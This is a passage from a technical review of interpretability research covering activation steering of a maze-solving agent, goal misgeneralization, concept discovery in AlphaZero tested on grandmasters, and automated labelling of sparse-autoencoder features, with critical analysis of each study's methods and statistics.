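The cheese's position matters only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected. But Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is smaller than it would be if those channels carried only that information. The average may also understate the effect, since it includes many corridor squares where the mouse has no real choice.

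### Moving the target by hand

Next, the researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and let the rest of the network run as usual. The mouse often went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited point, ignoring the real cheese.

They scored this "retargeting" with a normalised path probability. For a target t steps away, they multiplied the probabilities of the correct actions along the shortest path and took the t-th root:

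P = [π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a at square s. Taking the root keeps the score from falling merely because a target is far away. On 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average score over all target squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they set one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels. These scores are roughly probabilities per step. A mouse with a constant 0.647 chance of the right move would complete a ten-step path without error about 1.3% of the time, though it could still reach the target after some wrong moves.

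Retargeting worked less well for squares far from the route between the bottom-left corner, where the mouse starts, and the top right. It still raised the path probability at every distance compared with the unedited network. That comparison is necessary because an agent may go to the chosen place anyway. When Bush and colleagues steered their Sokoban agent along chosen routes, they succeeded in 90–99% of cases using directions from trained probes, depending on the layer, and in about 30% using directions from untrained probes.

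Real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that other mechanisms outside the eleven channels also drive cheese-seeking. They are probably right, but raising one number per channel may also be a crude imitation of the pattern that real cheese produces. A fairer test would copy all eleven channels from a run on the same maze with cheese at the target. If the mouse still went to the target less reliably than it does with real cheese, other parts of the network would have to account for the difference.

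An edit can also work by pushing a network into a state it never normally enters. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this in two language models. Their successful steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change in activations, and steering at the natural scale had little effect. Mini and colleagues tuned the +5.5 by hand on one maze, whereas their resampling experiment used only values the network had produced itself, so the resampling experiment is better evidence of how the mouse normally chooses.

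### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The researchers also made two steering vectors by subtracting one run of the network from another. Let A(m, c, x) be the activations at the same layer for maze layout m, cheese at c and the mouse at x. Let s be the starting square and ∅ mean that there is no cheese. Then

V_cheese = A(m, c, s) − A(m, ∅, s)

V_top-right = A(m′, c, s) − A(m, c, s)

where m′ is the same maze with an added path to a square higher up in the top right. (The paper's main text prints the second formula with the mazes in the opposite order and no cheese in m′, but its appendix and Turner's own account both subtract the original maze from the altered one.) As the mouse moves around, the researchers replace its activations with A(m, c, x) + αV, where α is +1 to add the vector and −1 to subtract it.

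The researchers measured the effects at the decision squares of 100 mazes. The table's last column gives a possible explanation that treats each vector as a change in what the mouse sees.

| Edit | Effect on behaviour | Change in what the mouse sees |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to head for the cheese | The cheese disappears |
| Add the cheese vector | No clear change | None, as the cheese is already there |
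| Add the top-right vector | More likely to head for the corner | A path to the far corner appears |
| Subtract the top-right vector | No clear change | None, as that path is already missing |

The asymmetry puzzled the researchers, and Turner wrote that he wished he knew the reason. The explanation in the table needs the further assumption that later layers respond little to a stronger signal for something already present or already absent. If it is right, adding the cheese vector in a maze without cheese should attract the mouse to the empty spot, much as the edits to channel 55 did. Subtracting the top-right vector in a maze that already has the extra path should also make the corner less attractive.

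Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, found a different asymmetry in networks that solve mazes written as text. They used sparse autoencoders to identify features that marked open connections between neighbouring cells, and activating these features was more effective than suppressing them. The top-right vector also works better when added, but the cheese vector works better when subtracted, so adding is not always more effective than removing.

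Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner. Turner found that the top-right vector from one maze often worked in another, though a vector from a small maze could send the mouse to the middle of a larger one. In one maze, adding the vector at 20 times its normal strength made the mouse's actions incoherent. The cheese vector method also worked on the other networks that sometimes went out of their way for cheese.

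### Seeing cheese or wanting it

Mini and colleagues describe their edits as working through the network's "internal motivational API", as if they were changing what the mouse wants. In their appendix, however, they favour the interpretation that subtracting the cheese vector probably removes the mouse's ability to see cheese at a particular location. In some mazes, the mouse behaved exactly as it did when the researchers deleted the cheese from the picture, though in a few it behaved differently.

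The resemblance to hiding the cheese is weaker evidence than it looks, because it follows largely from how the researchers built the vector. At the starting square, subtracting the vector gives

A(m, c, s) − [A(m, c, s) − A(m, ∅, s)] = A(m, ∅, s)

which is exactly the activations without cheese. At another square x, the result matches A(m, ∅, x) if the cheese contributes the same amount to the activations wherever the mouse stands. This is often likely to be nearly true halfway through a convolutional network, where cheese mainly affects the activations near its own position. The subtraction would then remove everything that the cheese contributes at that layer. If the layer contained both a record of the cheese and a desire that the cheese triggers, both would disappear.

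A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the first. A general desire for cheese should not depend on location in this way. Retargeting also supports the perceptual interpretation. The mouse sometimes ignored the point researchers marked in channel 55, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. The channel seems to represent where cheese is, while the decision to pursue it depends on something else.

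One could reply that motivation is just the computations that draw the mouse towards a target, including a map of the target's position. There may also be no fact about whether this network's map represents the cheese's location or the mouse's goal. Reaching the cheese always earned a reward in training, so nothing pushed the network to represent "cheese is here" separately from "go here".

To separate the mouse's perception of cheese from its desire for it, researchers would need cheese that the mouse can see but doesn't want. They could train a new agent in mazes where the background colour shows whether cheese brings a reward or a penalty. Activations that track the cheese's position on both backgrounds would represent perception, and those that change with the background while the cheese stays in place would be candidates for its value. An edit that removed the perception of cheese would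 cause the mouse to walk into penalized cheese by accident, whereas a mouse that had lost only its desire for cheese could still avoid it.

An easier test is to check whether any channels in the existing 1×1 network track cheese. That network doesn't pursue cheese, so finding such channels would show that a network can track cheese without wanting it. Researchers could also judge the mouse's moves against a map decoded from its activations, as Arghal and colleagues did with their language model. If the mouse wants cheese and the decoded map has the cheese in the wrong place, the mouse should head there.

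### How the names shaped the findings

The investigators used their own words, "cheese" and "corner", at every stage. They defined decision squares by the paths to those two places, used regression to predict whether the mouse reached the cheese, chose channels that tracked the cheese, and built one vector for each word. Both words made sense given how Langosco and colleagues had trained the network, but "corner" fits rather loosely. The unedited mouse often stopped in a dead end short of the corner and went all the way only after Turner added the top-right vector. He described the vector's influence in one maze as "go up and then right". A tendency to move up and right would explain many of the same runs as a desire to reach the corner.

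A follow-up study, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined the same network's last convolutional layer. In mazes like those in training, a high total in channel 121 almost always meant that the path to the cheese led up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse went up in about 95% of the mazes where the total was high at the decision square, but this usually took it away from the cheese. "Go up" therefore describes the channel better than "cheese is up", the label that someone who studied only the training-like mazes might reasonably have chosen. Setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the mouse's success from 40% to 52%. This confirms that the channel influences behaviour, although weakening any upward push should help when the cheese is at the bottom.

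If the mouse's true goal had been neither cheese nor corner, the contrasts could have misled the investigators. Consider again the invented agent that collects items whose hidden quantity q exceeds 0.5. Suppose that its activations include a vector r when an item is red and a vector h when q is above 0.5. In training, nine of the ten red items have high q, as does one of the ten others. Averaging over each group and subtracting gives

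(r + 0.9h) − 0.1h = r + 0.8h

An investigator would call this a "redness vector". Adding it could well make the agent collect items it would otherwise leave, but only because of the 0.8h, so the causal test would succeed even though the name was wrong.

Mini and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing pairs of mazes that differed in only one respect. If the investigator in the invented room repainted a single item and left q unchanged, the contrast would be just r, and adding it to the activations would do nothing. The investigator could then rule out redness but would learn nothing about q, and someone who had never heard of q would be unlikely to vary it alone.

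Even if two mazes differ only in the cheese, the cheese has a colour, a shape and a size, and the mouse might be seeking any of them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how agents respond to these features separately. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some in one stage and some in two stages with different targets. They then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects, including some with colours or shapes absent from training.

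The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score and predicted that an agent would choose A over B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). For 89.7% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Shape tended to matter more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked.

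"It seeks red crosses" would be a poor description of many such agents. The 24 scores describe their preferences better and don't require a new word, but they cover only the objects the researchers drew. Brown and Young studied only the agents' behaviour, so it is still unknown how the networks represent these preferences.

### Steering without naming the goal first

An investigator with no word for a goal might build a steering vector from what the agent did instead of what it saw, by subtracting the average activations in runs that ended one way from those in runs that ended another. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, show why this can fail. Their agent can reach its destination by an upper or a lower route. At the square where the routes split, it receives the same observation whichever way it is about to go, so a network without memory computes the same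 activations h, and the difference there is h − h = 0. Any difference in the averages comes from squares the agent reaches after choosing, so it reflects the consequences of the choice.

The maze network has no memory, so comparing its activations in runs that ended at the cheese with those in runs that ended at the corner would also show no difference at the decision square of a given maze.

Poupart and colleagues instead calculate how a small change in the activations would alter the probability of the action that the agent took. They weight this by how well the run scored and average over many decisions:

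v = average of (G − b) × ∇ₕ log π(a|o)

G is the score that follows the decision, b is a baseline score, and the gradient ∇ₕ gives the direction in activation space that makes action a more likely given observation o. The gradients for "up" and "down" differ even when the activations are identical. Adding the resulting vector for the upper route raised the share of runs that took it from 43% to 82%, and adding a vector for the lower route raised that route's share from 57% to 83%. The contrast-based vectors barely changed either share. The method also worked in a football simulation, where it raised the completed passes of a team that rarely passed from 6 per match to about 30.

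This removes the need to name a concept, but someone still has to choose the score. In the two-route maze, the agent had learned only to reach its destination, and the researchers later used a vector to give it a preference for one route. The vector's success is therefore not evidence that the agent already had a preference. Poupart and colleagues caution that a vector's effect on behaviour does not establish what the vector means.

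Using words to select internal directions can also fail. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports an attempt to steer a robot towards red or yellow targets using directions selected with words such as "crimson" and "golden". Over ten runs per condition, the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Writing the colour into the robot's instructions worked better.

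In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual order by finding directions first and giving them meanings later. They studied robots that learned from demonstrations, not reinforcement-learning agents, but the method doesn't depend on that difference. Without labelling any motions, they trained 64 directions so that each changed the robot's predicted actions consistently across scenes and differently from the others. They then measured how far and which way each one moved the gripper. When a person clicked on a target, the system used these measurements to choose which directions to apply.

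On a real robot arm, this raised the success score from 32% to 79%. In a set of difficult simulated tasks, the learned directions raised success from 5.3% to 20.6%, while success with random directions was 4.9%. An investigator could use a similar search to find directions that matter to an agent before having words for them. But Gökmen and colleagues describe each direction by three numbers, the gripper's average movement along each axis. If a direction also changed which objects the robot preferred, those numbers would reflect only the gripper's movement.

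## Comparing the moves AlphaZero chose with those it rejected

A search for unnamed directions can also start from the agent's own choices. Before each move, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations and picks one. Schut and colleagues used these choices to look for concepts that nobody had labelled, then tested whether chess grandmasters could learn them. They first described the work in 2023. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), gives the grandmasters' raw scores.

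### How AlphaZero ranks its options

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search builds a tree of moves and replies, passes new positions to the network, and spends most of its effort on promising branches. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, gives the formula for Leela Chess Zero, the open-source version of AlphaZero. At each position s, the search tries the move a with the highest sum of its estimated value Q(s, a) and a bonus U(s, a):

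U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried a move, and c is a constant. The search tries a move early if the network favours it, but the move's bonus shrinks with each try, so the search keeps returning to it only if the results are good.

The search ranks lines of play, which are sequences of moves by both sides. Schut and colleagues pair the line AlphaZero prefers with one from the same search tree that has a lower estimated value or fewer visits. They ignore pairs in which the two lines have similar values and visit counts, because the choice between those lines may be arbitrary.

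Like the agent at the fork in Poupart, Beynier and Maudet's two-route maze, AlphaZero's network produces only one set of activations for the current position, so the activations to compare have to come from later positions in the chosen and rejected lines. Unlike that agent, AlphaZero examines those later positions before it moves, so what the network computes about them helps determine the choice.

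### From a preference to a vector

Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the activations of one layer. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations for the position at depth t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ those for the rejected line. If the concept explains the choice, the chosen line should score higher on it at every depth. They therefore solve

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

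‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising it tends to leave most entries at zero, which suits the requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. Lomasov and colleagues also used sparse vectors, but to separate positions that experts had labelled. This method needs no labelling because the search has already sorted the lines of play into better and worse.

AlphaZero may also prefer a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece. For those cases the researchers reverse the inequality, which only flips the sign of v. The optimisation can't show whether AlphaZero is seeking something or avoiding its opposite, so that part of the interpretation has to come from elsewhere.

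The researchers also add constraints from worse lines that branch off the chosen line at later moves. Each added constraint rules out some vectors that fit by accident and makes v less likely to blend several concepts.

As printed, the problem is always solved by setting v to zero, which makes both sides of every inequality zero and minimises ‖v‖₁. This solution would also make every chess position an example of the concept. The appendix to the 2023 version names the optimisation software, CVXPY, but gives no margin or normalisation that would exclude the zero vector, and the inequality in the journal version still has no margin. The researchers evidently obtained nonzero vectors, so their code presumably contained some such condition.

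A common remedy is to require the chosen line to win by at least 1, so that v·(z⁺ₜ − z⁻ₜ) ≥ 1. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the differences between chosen and rejected positions at two depths are (1, 0.2) and (0.5, −0.4). Then v = (v₁, v₂) must satisfy

v₁ + 0.2v₂ ≥ 1 and 0.5v₁ − 0.4v₂ ≥ 1

The left side of the second condition is at most half of |v₁| + |v₂|, so that sum must be at least 2. It equals 2 only when v₂ is zero, which gives v = (2, 0). This vector also satisfies the first condition, with a score of 2. Minimising ordinary length instead would give about (1.22, −0.98), which uses both activations. The concept is therefore the first activation alone only because of the preference for sparse vectors, since a mixture fits the data just as well. The size of the margin doesn't matter, because a margin of 2 would give (4, 0), which points the same way.

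A vector that fits is much easier to find in a real layer. In AlphaZero's layer 19, v has 16,384 entries. If there are fewer differences than that, and none is a linear combination of the others, some vector gives each of them a score of exactly 1. Finding a separating vector is therefore almost no evidence of a concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their vectors represent known concepts or apply to only one position, and they rely on filters to remove these.

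### Choosing the layers

To decide where to search, the researchers compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. They ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and computed the rank of each set's activations at several layers. Rank is the number of independent directions needed to build all the vectors in a set.

| Layer | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
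|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have the higher rank at layers 19 and 23, by 5.2% and 3.5%, so the researchers searched those layers. At the input, the ranks are almost equal, with AlphaZero's slightly lower. The researchers take this as a sign that the gap in later layers is not due only to more varied positions.

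Schut and colleagues treat rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, and conclude that AlphaZero's games encode features absent from human games. The ranks support only the weaker claim that activations from AlphaZero's games vary in more independent directions. An odd arrangement of pawns can add a direction as easily as a new strategy can. Rank also doesn't show which directions the activations vary in. Two sets of activations could both have rank 1 but share no direction, if one varied only along the first axis and the other only along the second. The activations for human games also come from AlphaZero's network, so they represent what that network computes about positions from grandmasters' games, not what grandmasters understand about them.

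### Which candidates survive

Before the optimisation, Schut and colleagues filtered positions from AlphaZero's games, keeping those on which two versions of the program, 75 points apart on the Elo rating scale, preferred different moves. By the standard Elo formula, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one, though the 2023 version of the paper gives 0.68. A disagreement suggests that the stronger version learned something late in training. The researchers accept that this filter favours complex concepts, which need not be new to people.

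The next filter is teachability, which tests whether examples of a concept help another network play similar positions. The examples, called prototypes, are positions where the chosen line scores at least as high on v as a rejected line at every depth. The student is the latest saved version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final version's top move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers train the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes, then measure how often the two agree on prototypes the student has not seen.

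Any student might improve by copying a stronger player, so comparison students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They improved much less than the students on the concept curriculum. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the concept students reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

This shows that the prototypes are good training material, but it is weaker evidence that each set conveys one particular concept. Students trained on prototypes also improved more than the comparison students when tested on random positions. If the prototypes had taught only a narrow concept, we would expect little advantage there. The prototypes may simply be harder or more instructive positions. A better comparison would train students on random positions matched for difficulty, or on prototypes of a different concept.

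The researchers report that this stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They give the figure when describing the rule for choosing a student, so it may mostly count concepts for which they found no suitable student, rather than concepts that students tried and failed to learn.

The last filter measures novelty. The researchers extract a set of basis vectors from the activations for human games and another from those for AlphaZero's games. They then try to rebuild v from k vectors of each set. The novelty score is

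(squared error using human games) − (squared error using AlphaZero's games)

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and k = 1, with (1, 0) as the human basis vector and (0, 1) as AlphaZero's. The human vector recovers the 0.6 and leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64. AlphaZero's recovers the 0.8 and leaves an error of 0.6² = 0.36. The score is the difference, 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, which is positive, so v counts as novel at this k. A concept passes only if its score is positive at every k the researchers try.

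The second filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

In the example, the human basis still accounts for 36% of v, so a concept can count as novel even if it appears in human games, provided it fits AlphaZero's games better. The vectors may have an advantage from the start because they come from positions in AlphaZero's own games. Human games are also an imperfect record of human knowledge. A grandmaster may understand a slow plan but avoid it because time is limited, or because a simpler move sets a trap for a particular opponent. Schut and colleagues mention such motives when they discuss why people and AlphaZero play differently.

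Still, this is better evidence of unfamiliar concepts than Lomasov and colleagues' low probe scores. The contrast method produces specific vectors and chess positions that others can examine.

### A causal test, but for concepts with names

None of these filters tests whether AlphaZero uses the vectors to choose its moves. A vector can separate good lines from bad ones because it tracks something that usually accompanies good play.

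Schut and colleagues included a test of this kind in the 2023 version. They amplified concept vectors in AlphaZero's activations on puzzles from the Strategic Test Suite, 1,500 positions that experts have sorted by strategic theme, so the concepts already had human names. The test is a reasonable check on the optimisation, because a method that can't recover a useful vector for a known theme would probably fail on an unknown one. It doesn't establish that the vectors behind the grandmasters' puzzles influence AlphaZero's play.

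The same intervention would work for concepts that have no human name. Researchers could take positions where the network prefers a natural move but the full search prefers the concept's move, amplify the concept's vector, and see whether the network switches to the concept's move. Repeating the test with random vectors of equal size and sparsity would show how often any disturbance causes the same switch. Without such a test, the vectors are candidate representations that nobody has yet shown to drive behaviour.

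### Four grandmasters

For the final test, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all former or current world champions, and gave each a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, the grandmasters tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and in the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last phases at random and never showed the players a name or description for any concept.

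| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 version gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which corresponds to 7 of 16 puzzles. The journal version prints 7 of 15 beside a gain of 6%, but that gain also fits 16 puzzles better. The paper reports that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this seems to count the first batch twice, because the players saw it again in the learning phase. Each player attempted between 24 and about 32 different puzzles.

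All four players improved, and together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. These numbers are small, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle.

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The average matches the table, which shows 11 more puzzles solved over 13 concepts, but the standard error does not. Because each change is a whole number of puzzles, eight rises and two falls that add up to a gain of 11 would give a standard error of at least about 0.32.

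With that figure, the average gain is 2.7 standard errors above zero, which would still count as significant by the usual convention. But it is the most favourable case, and the calculation treats 13 results from four people as independent. A cruder check counts only whether each score rose or fell. If both were equally likely, at least eight of the ten scores that changed would rise about 5% of the time. The results suggest improvement but don't firmly establish it, and the researchers say the study should be seen only as a proof of concept.

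### What the grandmasters may have learned

The cause of the improvement is harder to establish because the study describes no control group. The grandmasters may have learned the concepts, but they may also have learned that these puzzles tend to have strange answers, and so stopped playing the natural move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, and reply that top players routinely look for non-obvious ideas and are probably less easily primed than weaker ones.

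That reply is plausible for ordinary chess, but the grandmasters solved only a quarter of the first puzzles, so their usual habits were not enough. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to equally surprising positions unrelated to the concepts, and then taken the same final test. The student networks had roughly this kind of comparison, since some trained on random positions. Because there are so few world champions, the researchers could instead have taught each player some concepts and tested that player on others.

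A controlled experiment on people learning from machines is possible with an easier task. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) asked 1,155 people to earn points by choosing ten moves through a network of links. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid such losses, but a learning algorithm found the strategy after training on 1,000 networks.

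The researchers randomly assigned participants to 30 populations, each with five generations. In 15 of these, the first generation included three machine players. People in later generations picked a player from the previous generation and copied that player's moves before attempting the task themselves. In the human-only populations, one of the 600 participants discovered the strategy, and four others then learned it. In nine of the 15 populations that began with machines, people used it in every generation. The comparison with the human-only populations shows that the machines caused the difference.

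About 30% to 50% of participants in the populations with machines also described the strategy in writing, although they had seen only moves and no written description. People can therefore learn a machine's strategy from examples and then put it into words. But this strategy, "take losses early", is much easier to express in ordinary language than the concepts in the chess study. Brinkmann and colleagues show that people can learn this way, but not that the grandmasters did.

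The chess study treated a puzzle as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so a different move of equal strength would count as a failure. This is a flaw if the aim is to make people better at chess, and playing out the alternatives against a strong engine would help. Agreement with AlphaZero is closer to the right measure for an investigator who wants to know what a system pursues, because the investigator needs to predict the system's choices, including any bad ones.

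### A concept without a good description

On one concept the researchers describe, a grandmaster's score rose from none of four puzzles to two of four. In one of these puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, following the usual advice to bring pieces out and control the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. White gains nothing obvious, but the pawn move weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and keep the better position, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6.

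Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king many moves later. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn advance it prepares "not natural".

Schut and colleagues summarise the concept as using tactical motifs that exploit the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often while improving the placement of White's or Black's pieces. That description would fit a great deal of good chess, so a player could hardly use it alone to pick out the bishop move. The researchers concede that what the two puzzles have in common may not be immediately clear, and say that another concept is hard to label without oversimplifying.

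They also tried to place the concept among familiar ones by fitting a graph whose links reflect how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. The new concept had a positive link to a measure of White's space and positive links in both directions with recapturing pieces. These links give an investigator some useful clues, but they don't show what distinguishes the concept from other plans that gain space or win material back.

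A good description may be lacking because AlphaZero uses a concept that has no name, or because it uses familiar concepts in circumstances where people would not think of applying them. Schut and colleagues lean towards the second explanation when they conjecture that people and AlphaZero associate concepts with positions differently. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but combining them in that position is surprising. If the second explanation is right, a longer description that spelled out the circumstances might be enough.

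The vector could also mix several plans that happen to share a direction, and the puzzles would then have nothing else in common to describe. A grandmaster's improvement on two puzzles can't rule this out. Other experts could help by sorting unseen positions according to whether they illustrate the concept. If their sorting matched the vector's and one another's, they would have recognised something real, even if they couldn't say what it was.

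The failures are just as hard to interpret. Schut and colleagues suggest that some concepts may be harder to teach, some puzzles may have been harder than others, and players may have overthought their answers. With four puzzles before and four after, a drop from two correct to one fits all of these explanations, so a concept that one grandmaster didn't learn in a short session may still be learnable.

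### Intermediate aims within a known final goal

Schut and colleagues separate the final goal of AlphaZero's plans, which is to get the best result, from the intermediate aims that serve it in a particular position, such as winning a certain piece or controlling more of the board. They look for concepts behind the intermediate aims. Nobody had to discover that AlphaZero plays to win, because its developers trained it to do so and its results confirm it.

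Knowing that AlphaZero's final goal was to win helped at nearly every stage. The researchers knew what its search was estimating when it ranked one line above another, and they could check a strange move by playing on to see who came out ahead. Knowing the goal also let the grandmasters make sense of what they saw. Provoking a pawn to h6 looks like a waste of time until someone connects it with an attack on the king, and the grandmasters already knew why such an attack matters. A final goal can't be explained this way, because it serves no further purpose. If AlphaZero had been pursuing something other than victory, the grandmasters might have dismissed its best moves as blunders.

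Without this knowledge, an investigator could still compare chosen and rejected options and test whether a student learns to imitate the choices. But the method needs access to the agent's ranking of its options. AlphaZero's search tree contains thousands of explicit comparisons, whereas many networks produce an action without recording the alternatives.

To find a representation of a final goal, an investigator would pool contrasts from many different situations and look for one direction that fits them all. Such a representation should separate better from worse outcomes wherever the agent has a choice. An intermediate aim matters only in some positions, so a vector for it can fit just a few lines of play.

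Poupart tried something close to this on Leela, though he was looking for planning concepts. He trained a sparse autoencoder on pairs of positions from better and worse lines. It divides its features into common ones, c, and differentiating ones, d. Besides the usual reconstruction error, the training minimises

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The first term penalises common features that differ between the two positions, and the second penalises differentiating features that are active in both. A linear probe then tried to tell from the features which kind of line a position came from. Its F1 score was 0.57 on the differentiating features and 0.58 on all of them, while guessing by coin flip on such paired data would score about 0.5.

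The probe could barely detect which line Leela preferred. Leela's network outputs an estimate of who is winning, so it must have had the information, and the failure more likely lies in the features or in the choice of lines. Poupart reports that some features had little use, and that the network encodes similar positions quite differently for White and Black because it flips the board. An investigator who knew the system's goal would respond to such a weak result by looking for faults in the method, but one who didn't might conclude that there was no consistent goal to find.

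Even a strong result wouldn't show whether a direction represents a final goal or an intermediate aim, because some intermediate aims are useful in almost every position. Suppose an investigator doesn't know whether a chess program plays to win or to finish with the most valuable pieces. In most positions, the line that wins material also improves the chance of victory, so a direction for either goal would separate the chosen lines from the rejected ones. The queen sacrifice after the pawn reaches h6 is an exception. A program that plays it gives up material for something else, so keeping material can't be its only final goal. The investigator would need more positions like this to tell whether the program is trying to win or, say, to expose the enemy king.

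## Labelling features automatically and checking what the label leaves out

Sparse autoencoders for language models typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, which is too many to study by hand. Researchers therefore ask a language model to write a short description of each feature, called an automated label. An investigator looking for a goal may read only a feature's label. If the feature represents a concept with no name, the model still has to describe it in existing words, and the result may look just like an accurate label.

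### From active passages to a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at OpenAI. They labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL, each of which is a single activation and not a dictionary item. Researchers now apply the same steps to features:

1. Run a large amount of text through the network and record where the feature is active.
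2. Show a describing model some of the active passages, with the activations marked, and ask what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a model that cannot see the activations, and ask it to predict them on a set of passages.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

In the original version, GPT-4 wrote the labels and made the predictions. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a later project used a similar approach on features of Claude 3 Sonnet.

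OpenAI's summary of the work reports labels for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. One possible reason given in the summary is that a neuron could represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no words for.

The method has since become much cheaper. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with the open model Llama 3.1 would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

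Researchers still differ in which passages they show the describing model. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses only the 15 responses with the strongest activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) samples documents from several levels of activation, including some that don't activate the feature. It limits each label to 20 words and scores it on 50 documents.

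### How a poor label can get a perfect score

Suppose a feature is active on 40 of 1,000 passages. In the ten with the strongest activations, someone apologises for being late, so the describing model writes "apologies". Fifty of the passages contain an apology:

| | Feature active | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an apology | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| No apology | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

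The feature is active on 20 of the 50 passages that fit the label, so the label's precision is 40%. The label fits 20 of the 40 passages on which the feature is active, so its recall is 50%.

Now suppose researchers score the label on the ten strongest activations and ten silent passages chosen at random. All ten active passages contain an apology. Each silent passage has a 30/960 chance of containing one, so there is about a 73% chance that none of the ten does. In that case the label would be right about all 20 passages, even though its correlation with the feature's activity over the full 1,000 is only 0.42.

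Counting correct predictions over all 1,000 passages would be misleading too, because the label gives 950 correct predictions, but a label that fitted no passage would give 960.

Suppose the other 20 active passages are about delayed trains and overdue bills, and no silent passage mentions anything late. The label "something is late" would then match every active passage and no silent one. The concept would have a familiar description, which the describing model missed because the strongest examples happened to contain apologies.

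Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that this kind of error was common. The original scores used five passages with top activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it, then put these into sentences and checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also collected text on which the neuron was active and checked whether it fitted the label.

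The labels had an average precision of 64% and an average recall of 50%. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The labels' original scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the new measure of accuracy. A weak correlation is partly to be expected, because every label tested had originally scored between 0.8 and 1.

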